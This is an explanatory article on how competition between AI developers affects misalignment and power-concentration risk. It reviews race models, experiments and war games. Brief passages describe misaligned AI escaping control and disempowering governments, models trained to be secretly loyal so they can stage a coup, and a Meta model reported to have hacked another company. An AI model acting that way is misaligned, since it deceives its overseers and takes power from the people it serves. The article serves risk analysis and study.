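# Competition in AI development as a check on concentrated power and a source of misalignment risk

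## What does it mean to say that competition lowers one AI risk and raises another?

Competition in AI development is the contest between companies, and between states, to build the most capable AI systems. Among companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, according to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Among states, the contest is mainly between the United States and China. Much of the concern is about who will first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

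Writers on AI risk commonly treat competition as harmful in every respect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right. It defines these as a race in which developers or states rush to release their systems and become more likely to release unsafe ones. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race between the superpowers, a country may lose to its rival, stumble into war, or help create AI that nobody controls. The usual argument is that precautions take time and money, and a developer with a rival close behind can spare less of both. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their AI efforts, applies this argument to AI takeover, the spread of dangerous technology, and coups.

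Cotra imagines a company so far ahead that police forces and armies must rely on its AI for protection, even against that same AI. Cotra raises the possibility of keeping several companies level, so that nobody depends on a single one, but points out that a tighter race leaves less slack for keeping AI under control. If that is right, close competition lowers the danger from an overly powerful company and raises the danger from AI itself. Informed people dispute both halves of this claim and disagree about which danger is larger.

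### Three risks

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate and acting ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have several separate worries about such a country.

Misalignment risk is the risk that advanced AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes human control. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Cotra cites, the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries are misaligned and cooperate to disempower the governments they are supposed to serve.

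An AI model might also follow instructions from anyone. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. A terrorist group without a trained biologist could have a model guide it through making a pathogen, and Amodei thinks this kind of terrorism could kill millions.

Power concentration means that a small group of people, a company or a state gains power that nobody else can check. AI could make this possible by obeying only them. For example, a company's leaders might train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and an army that cannot detect the loyalty might put those models in charge of its weapons. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how such systems could stage a coup without the leaders having to win over any soldiers.

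Amodei classes the seizure of power as misuse, since a person does it on purpose. There is good reason to separate it from other kinds of misuse when discussing competition, because if there is only one developer, fewer people may be able to get AI help with a pathogen, but fewer may also be able to stop a coup.

### One cause, effects of opposite sign

One cause can affect the risk of several diseases. Smoking raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, so quitting lowers both risks. The contraceptive pill, however, is linked to a higher risk of some cancers and a lower risk of another. The National Cancer Institute's *Oral Contraceptives and Cancer Risk* reports that women who had ever used the pill had a 7% higher risk of breast cancer than women who had never used it, and that in one study, women who used it for ten or more years had double the risk of cervical cancer. But women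 who had ever used the pill had a 30% to 50% lower risk of ovarian cancer. These findings are compatible because, as the American Cancer Society's *Birth Control & Cancer* explains, cancer is not a single disease, and different types have different causes.

The common view is that competition is like smoking, while the disputed claim is that it is more like the pill. The comparison with the pill suggests two cautions. First, those percentages don't show the pill's overall effect, because a small percentage rise in a common cancer can add more cases than a large percentage fall in a rare one prevents. Second, "the pill" was too broad a name for what did the harm, and "competition" is even broader. In a 2010 analysis of a study that follows more than 116,000 nurses, nearly all the extra breast cancer appeared among women who took one type of pill, in which the hormone dose changes in three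 stages over the month.

### Four things that go by the name of competition

"Competition" can refer to the number of developers, the first developer's lead over the second, the prize for arriving first, or the speed of development. Writers easily shift between these meanings. The expert study's definition of competitive dynamics, for instance, is a definition of racing, which means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than one would if no rival could get ahead. That definition excludes any benefit from competition. Rivalry is the broader condition in which several independent developers or states have similar capabilities, whether or not they race.

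Forethought treats the size of a country's lead, measured in time, as the main influence on how hard the United States and China race, because a country well ahead can use some of that time to be more cautious. Oddly, this means faster American AI development now could reduce racing later.

Developers have the most to gain from racing if the winner takes everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts ordinary competition over productivity, in which firms keep roughly proportional positions, with a race in which the first to achieve advanced AI might control entire markets or gain strategic dominance. The paper also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that joined the leaders in AI reasoning with far more efficient training than its richer competitors. Such efficiency lets more developers join the race without reducing what the winner stands to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum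 (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the gain would be so large, because they question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, there is less reason to race, but also less need for rivals to hold the winner in check.

Speed matters partly because, as Cotra argues, once AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same lead in calendar time becomes a much larger lead in capability. For example, if a company were three months ahead when AI made its research ten times faster, then by the time the runner-up reached the same point, the leader would have made as much progress as previously took thirty months.

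An invented industry shows that the four can vary independently. Three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models, and an inspectorate that can detect cheating limits how fast any of them may improve. The companies are still rivals, since each can expose faults in the others' products, take their customers, and would oppose any attempt by another to seize power. But they do not race, because a company that skips its safety tests saves some money and gains no lead.

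If the limit is lifted and nothing else changes, the three companies still have equal models, and each has a reason to hurry. If the limit is lifted but Ash is two years ahead, Ash has time for a long pause to do safety work, though Birch and Cedar may be unable to stop it if it uses its models to take power. If the three are level but can copy any advance within a week, finishing first is hardly worth a risk. A government could also merge all three and demand a finished system by a fixed date. The industry would then have no competitors, but the work might be as hasty as before.

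Both risks in Cotra's dilemma depend on the size of the front-runner's lead. A longer lead gives it more time for caution but also more room to dominate. Slowing development or shrinking the prize for winning is more promising than changing the lead, because either could ease the pressure on safety without removing a rival. Anyone who fears both dangers would therefore naturally try a limit that binds every developer equally, though somebody must hold enough power to enforce it. Having more developers would still add risk under such a limit, because three companies are three separate chances to build a misaligned system, even if none of them hurries.

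### Unipolar and multipolar outcomes

Competition in AI could end in a unipolar outcome, in which a single actor holds advanced AI, or a multipolar one, in which several actors hold AI of similar strength. The terms come from international relations, where they describe a world with one dominant state or several. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility of an extreme unipolar outcome, in which the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI).

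The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the related term "singleton" for a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. This could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code so widely shared and enforced that it coordinated the whole world's behaviour. A singleton is different from a unipolar outcome in AI, because a world republic could license a dozen equal developers, and a lone developer could still answer to courts and a parliament.

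Bostrom's list of the advantages and disadvantages of a singleton anticipates much of the present dispute. A singleton could end arms races, which a world of independent powers may be unable to do, but if it turns bad, the whole civilisation turns bad with it. A badly run state today may lose ground to competitors, lose people to emigration, or reform after seeing a neighbour do better, but a bad singleton would face none of these corrections. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

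### Fewer developers, several, or none yet

People who want fewer AI developers argue mainly from safety. As 80,000 Hours describes their case, without endorsing it, a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to skimp on precautions, and catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. But the race to become the sole developer could raise the stakes and make powerful actors more willing to gamble. Merging the Western projects would also leave out China, which Forethought expects would speed up in response.

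People who want several developers base their case on freedom. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety", with several leading laboratories whose models have different values and can check one another. Meta has a commercial interest in rules that leave it free to compete. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg also opposes policies that would delay American releases by even a month, but that is a separate position, because Ash, Birch and Cedar would balance one another just as well if they all moved at half the speed.

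Forethought reaches the same conclusion with far more doubt. Its best guess is that merging the Western projects would be net bad because it would concentrate power. It also argues that rivalry may even help safety, since competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. Much depends on the chance of doom from misalignment, which Forethought puts below 10%, lower than many others do by its own account. Someone who put it at 50% could accept much of this reasoning and still prefer a single project, provided that a merger actually slowed development.

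A third group wants nobody to proceed yet. If no developer can reliably control advanced AI, their number matters much less, and rivals whose own systems disobey them cannot check anyone else's power. Nate Sharpe, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, asked whether it would be better to avoid the trade-off altogether by stopping before AI matches human AI researchers. In January 2026, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, because authoritarian states would carry on if companies in democracies held back. Amodei preferred to deny those states advanced chips and spend the resulting lead on more careful development. Rendall and colleagues, however, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to do so.

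## How does racing change the care developers take?

A close rival may leave a developer less time and money for precautions. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races to study how much care developers would give up as a result, and whether each new rival would make them give up more. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The models describe what calculating players would do, and real people and companies may behave differently.

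### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later papers revise. In it, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

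Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with n teams is one case in n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and five teams each choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Safety falls as more teams compete because each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by taking fewer precautions.

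In this model, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and maximum capability µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that finds a rival close behind has the most to gain from skimping on safety.

Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. Then only the weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a field of five than in a field of two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

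*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom when it arrives is higher. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to them of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they still race.

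Dziuda's explanation, reported by the policy school where two of the three economists work (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. A chief executive could therefore sincerely warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it, and could also sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry.

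Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend more on precautions, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with a handful of developers, which roughly describes frontier AI today.

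### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the temptation to hurry. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

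A more capable AI is more dangerous, and both training it and keeping it in use carry some risk. Safety research gradually builds knowledge that reduces both risks. Delay therefore means that people know more about safety when each new level of capability arrives, but also that they live longer with each dangerous system along the way. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm of the extra exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

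Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. The value of a month, V, is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every lab delayed. In equilibrium, a racing lab accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, is the fraction of its final payoff that a lab would give up to receive that payoff a month sooner. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much arriving early helps a lab win the market. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. π is the part of the labs' combined final value that goes only to the winner.

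The baseline has three labs, with r set to 0.25% and κ to 0.075. This κ means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. The winner's prize is half of the total value, so π is 0.5. Suppose the labs are Ash, Birch and Cedar from earlier, and Ash is considering finishing a month later.

Waiting costs Ash 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later. It also gives Birch and Cedar a better chance at the prize, which costs Ash another κ × (2/3) × π, or 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Waiting makes the world a little safer, but Ash delays only its own systems, which carry a third of the industry's hazard, so the benefit is V/3. Ash waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25% a month.

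That hurdle has three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.25%. Another 0.50% arises because Ash ignores the danger its speed creates for Birch and Cedar. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, all three labs would wait together. The delay would remove the whole of V without changing any lab's chance at the prize, so the labs would be willing to wait whenever V was above 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore turns down delays up to 33 times as valuable as they need to be to serve the labs' joint interest. In the baseline, a month of delay removes more hazard when labs are going fast than when they are going slowly, so the higher the V that labs require before they wait, the faster they race.

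| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

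The 75% is an input that Gan takes, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that three racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The other rows show what would follow if all these assumptions were true. The only catastrophe in the model is misaligned AI escaping control. The model leaves out concentration of power, since nobody in it can use AI to dominate anyone else, so it can be used to estimate the danger that a third lab adds but not any protection that lab provides.

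Halving the contest's sensitivity to speed lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs does. This supports the idea that a smaller reward for finishing first could ease the pressure on safety without removing any rival. If the prize did not depend on speed at all, the three labs would use 0.33% of their computing power for capability research and the risk would be 12%.

The common rule is less practical than it looks from the 6% figure. It would nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power, and Gan's labs find it attractive partly because the model leaves out the revenue they would earn along the way. The model also leaves out the benefits of better AI to customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause to everyone except the labs. If the rule could delay AI by only a year, the risk would still be 47%.

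People who think misaligned AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe will see less benefit in slowing down. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule now lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%. The contest also matters less. Removing it before making labs count the full danger of their own research closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the baseline. Removing it afterwards closes 20%, compared with 39% in the baseline. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other.

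If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for one another's danger are enough to make the labs hurry, even without a contest. Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The baseline also breaks down if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by hurrying. In a nine-month takeoff, this benefit is still smaller than the lab's loss of safety knowledge, but it makes the value of a month fall once labs spend more than 16% of their computing power on research. No value of κ then makes them settle on half, and at the baseline κ they race as fast as they can.

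### One careful lab, and labs that share everything

A lab worried by these numbers might decide to slow down on its own. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction that would come from holding all three labs to the same pace. All three could promise to go slowly, but each would gain by breaking the promise.

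UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account, in which a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, labs respond to a competitor's small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases. A lab that restrains itself can therefore expect to lower the risk somewhat, but it cannot count on a large response from its competitors.

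Requiring more safety work also helps less when labs are racing, because they respond by doing more capability research. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that lets each company set its own speed.

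Gan's most surprising result is that labs slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone enforcing it, if each lab publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable as soon as it learns it. No lab can then get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward, so a lab can no longer treat most of the resulting danger as somebody else's. Similarly, companies in the earlier invented industry had little reason to race because they could copy any advance within a week.

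Publication would have to be complete and immediate. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and any research it never publishes gives it a reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the findings too, and misuse, which would matter a great deal if everyone could read how to build the world's most capable AI.

### Can more rivals make each one more careful?

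In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that having two competitors can be worse than having any other number. In the model, each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone dies. Since the danger depends on the loosest player, nobody becomes safer by being stricter than the rest, and in equilibrium all players choose equally loose restraints.

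When risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + w/N)/(αw)],

where w is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how far a stronger technology decides the contest. Suppose winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, and the contest is very sensitive to strength (α = 30). The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players, 39% with three, and 21% with ten. A lone player would take no risk, since it would win anyway.

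The decline occurs partly because adding players makes a slightly stronger technology less likely to determine whether a player wins. The reason for caution also remains, since death is just as bad for a player however many others die with it.

Gan's labs seem to behave in the opposite way, mostly because of an assumption about danger. In the main version, Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed, so each lab's share shrinks as more labs join. When Gan gives every lab's systems a fixed hazard of their own, the contest's part of the hurdle has the same mathematical form as Polborn's. It peaks at three labs in Gan's example, where the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps without it, and at two in Polborn's, where winning is worth less than staying alive. Beyond the peak, each lab may become more careful as others join.

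That does not make a crowded industry safer. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because each brings another dangerous system. Polborn's model has no such effect, since only the least careful player's choice matters. The model also holds fixed how much the most eager player wants to win. In practice, a new entrant might be more reckless than anyone already in the race, and in this model the others would follow it. Even without such an entrant, the model always has another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

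Firms may also deploy AI too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy too early, but that some may wait to learn from a rival's experiments what is safe. They expect premature deployment to be more likely when firms' technologies are closely related.

### Danger that makes restraint pay

In all but the last of the models so far, developers make one choice and stick to it, whereas real developers watch one another and can change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Once either firm's capability is ahead, a disaster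 may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. The firms care only about profit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's advances. A firm that races advances faster by 1 − g than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. Whatever its rival does, a firm adds (1 − g)α to its own profit growth by racing. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single rate, the effective hazard, and compare it with these two gains.

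- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth the risk to both firms, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If it is between the two gains, both firms would do better by pacing, and they can do so, but they can also get stuck in a race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, slowing down pays even against a rival that never does. Pacing is then an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, which falls between them. A firm slightly ahead could go slowly until its rival caught up, then resume racing. If the rival never slows, this earns the firm 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, while racing immediately earns 0.345. The firm therefore races, but only because it expects its rival to race. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching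 up, it would let the rival catch up, and the two would pace together from then on.

Companies that care only about money may still restrain themselves without a regulator if the danger to their money is large enough. But a disaster would harm the rest of the world far more than it would harm two companies, so a risk too low to restrain them may still be much too high for everyone else. Restraint also depends on the firms recognising the danger. If both wrongly believed the risk was low, they would race when better-informed firms would hold back.

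Pacing between the two boundaries also depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that can keep a new model secret for a while. A firm that races secretly builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. With the same figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Racing is worth only 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but this rises towards 0.417 as the secret lasts longer, so a long enough delay makes racing more attractive than pacing. If the hazard is above the upper boundary, secrecy does no harm, because a firm would not gain from racing even if nobody noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by tracking the progress of companies' unreleased models.

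### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams were safest when they knew nothing. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, which gives each a reason not to start a race.

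Even in a race with a single choice, information about a rival can improve safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, revise Armstrong's model for two states and add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. When two states learn each other's strength, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close. The harm from discovering a close rival outweighs the benefit of discovering a distant one in a very decisive race, but in a less decisive race the benefit is greater and openness is safer than secrecy. In the case they plot, the switch comes at the point where an advantage equal to a tenth of the full range of safety levels gives a state odds of about 1.8 to 1 of winning. Armstrong's result is the extreme case in which the better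 performer always wins.

Knowing a rival's strength can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War has examples of both. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. Knowing this earlier might have prevented some of the rush. In contrast, the United States treated its satellite programme as a low priority until the Soviet launch of Sputnik revealed a close race, and then hurried to put up a satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

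The effect of a close race also depends on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn more about a technology over time and can wait to use it until they know how to do so safely. A state that is far behind waits because it has little hope of winning even if it gambles. A state that is only moderately hostile to the leader also waits. The dangerous case is a bitter rival that is behind but close enough to win by cutting corners, and its gamble may push the leader to take risks too. The danger falls if such a rival catches up, but rises if a friendlier or weaker one does. For example, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe doubt that Britain would take great risks to keep up with a new American weapon, but think that Russia might.

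Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can sometimes make a disaster more likely, because it encourages states to use powerful versions they would otherwise have avoided. In Gan's model, labs that have to do more safety research also speed up, but this cancels only part of the safety benefit. A model by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that states' incentives will continue to favour accelerating AGI development.

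### How a lead buys time for safety

A developer with a wide lead should be able to take more care than one in a close race. In Armstrong's model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to complete safety. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and halving the enmity raises that to 0.6. The leader can be this careful because the runner-up would not find it worthwhile to take the risks needed to overtake. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in the most decisive races, but there the laggard is less careful than the leader at any given gap. With enmity at 0.9, it takes only a tenth of the leader's precautions.

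A developer with a six-month lead can pause for six months to work on safety and resume level with its rival. In Gan's baseline, each month of safety research reduces the remaining danger by about 8%, and a year's pause at the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another figure Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, which gave it for a system of government risk limits.

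By Gan's equations, an early pause lowers risk more than a later one. If computing power doesn't grow during the pause, stopping for three months at the very start lowers the risk from 75% to about 66%. The same pause halfway up the scale of capability lowers it only to about 72%, because a much more dangerous AI stays in use during the pause. Halfway up the scale is also when a leader has the most to lose by stopping. In the baseline, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 months to cover the second, so a leader three months ahead would reach the top while its rival was only halfway up.

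A leader might not use any of its extra time for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose capability is near the safety threshold may stop and let its rival catch up if the hazard is high enough. If safety knowledge is far behind, waiting for it would cost too much profit, so the leader never stops racing. According to Stafford and colleagues, a bitter rival is most likely to gamble when it is behind but can still win, so a lead deters it only if the lead is wide enough to make the gamble hopeless.

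The value of a careful leader also depends on what happens after it finishes. In Armstrong's model, the first AI ends the race, so only the winner's precautions count. In Gan's model, each lab's systems are a separate source of danger, so a pause by one of three labs leaves the danger from the other two. A lead therefore improves safety most if the first developer to finish can stop careless rivals from finishing too, though such a developer could also dominate them in other ways.

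## Do people and companies behave as the models predict?

Real developers calculate, but they also copy each other, misjudge odds and worry about their reputations. Researchers have watched people and language models play simplified AI races, and the leading companies have written down how they may respond to careless rivals.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, about nine on average,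 and players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

Only a winner could have a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe a third of the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

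Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. The table compares real players with simulated ones whose copying depends strongly on earnings. The simulation figures come from a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

| Maximum chance of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points each if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
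| Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe choices by simulated players | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Unsafe choices by people, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, since two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. When it is 90%, two reckless players lose most of the money, but each player is still strongly tempted to choose Unsafe. A player who did so only once in nine rounds, against a rival who always chose Safe, would take the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect 99 points instead of 59.

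People reacted to the size of the risk much less than the simulated players did. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% risk groups, and they found no difference. They later added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often. To match people's choices, they had to make the influence of earnings on copying in the model 200 times weaker. The gamble each player picked before the race, a measure of their taste for risk, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either.

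The rival's last move better predicted what a player would choose. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may hold back only as long as they see each other doing so.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to turn a 45% chance into 52%. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate associates trailing with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead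 were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The experiment also had no comparison group that played alone. Some people would probably have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, since it earned them 1.4 points more in every round whatever the other player did.

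### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

People also varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, while nearly all the games by the two Claude models fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Given the payoffs, its choices were closer to optimal than the average human player's.

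The wording of the instructions could affect a model's choices more than anything that happened in the race. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The most and least risk-averse people differed by about five points.

Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, which bears on whether extra rivals make each developer more reckless. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added, but the payoffs changed too, so the results don't isolate the effect of extra rivals. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of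 the race only 22% of the time.

Real AI laboratories face a different problem from these players. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, and only after a win, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Players could see their exact risk on a screen. They could not talk to their rivals, and they had no regulators, no customers and no safety research to spend money on. The experiment is some evidence that people will match a rival's risk-taking even if they don't especially like risk, but it doesn't show how often a board with billions of dollars at stake would do the same.

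### War games

Role-playing games come closer to real decisions but are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, during which a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort, and it may keep either of these secret. A facilitator decides the result of each action, narrates events, and usually rolls dice to determine whether the most advanced AI is safe.

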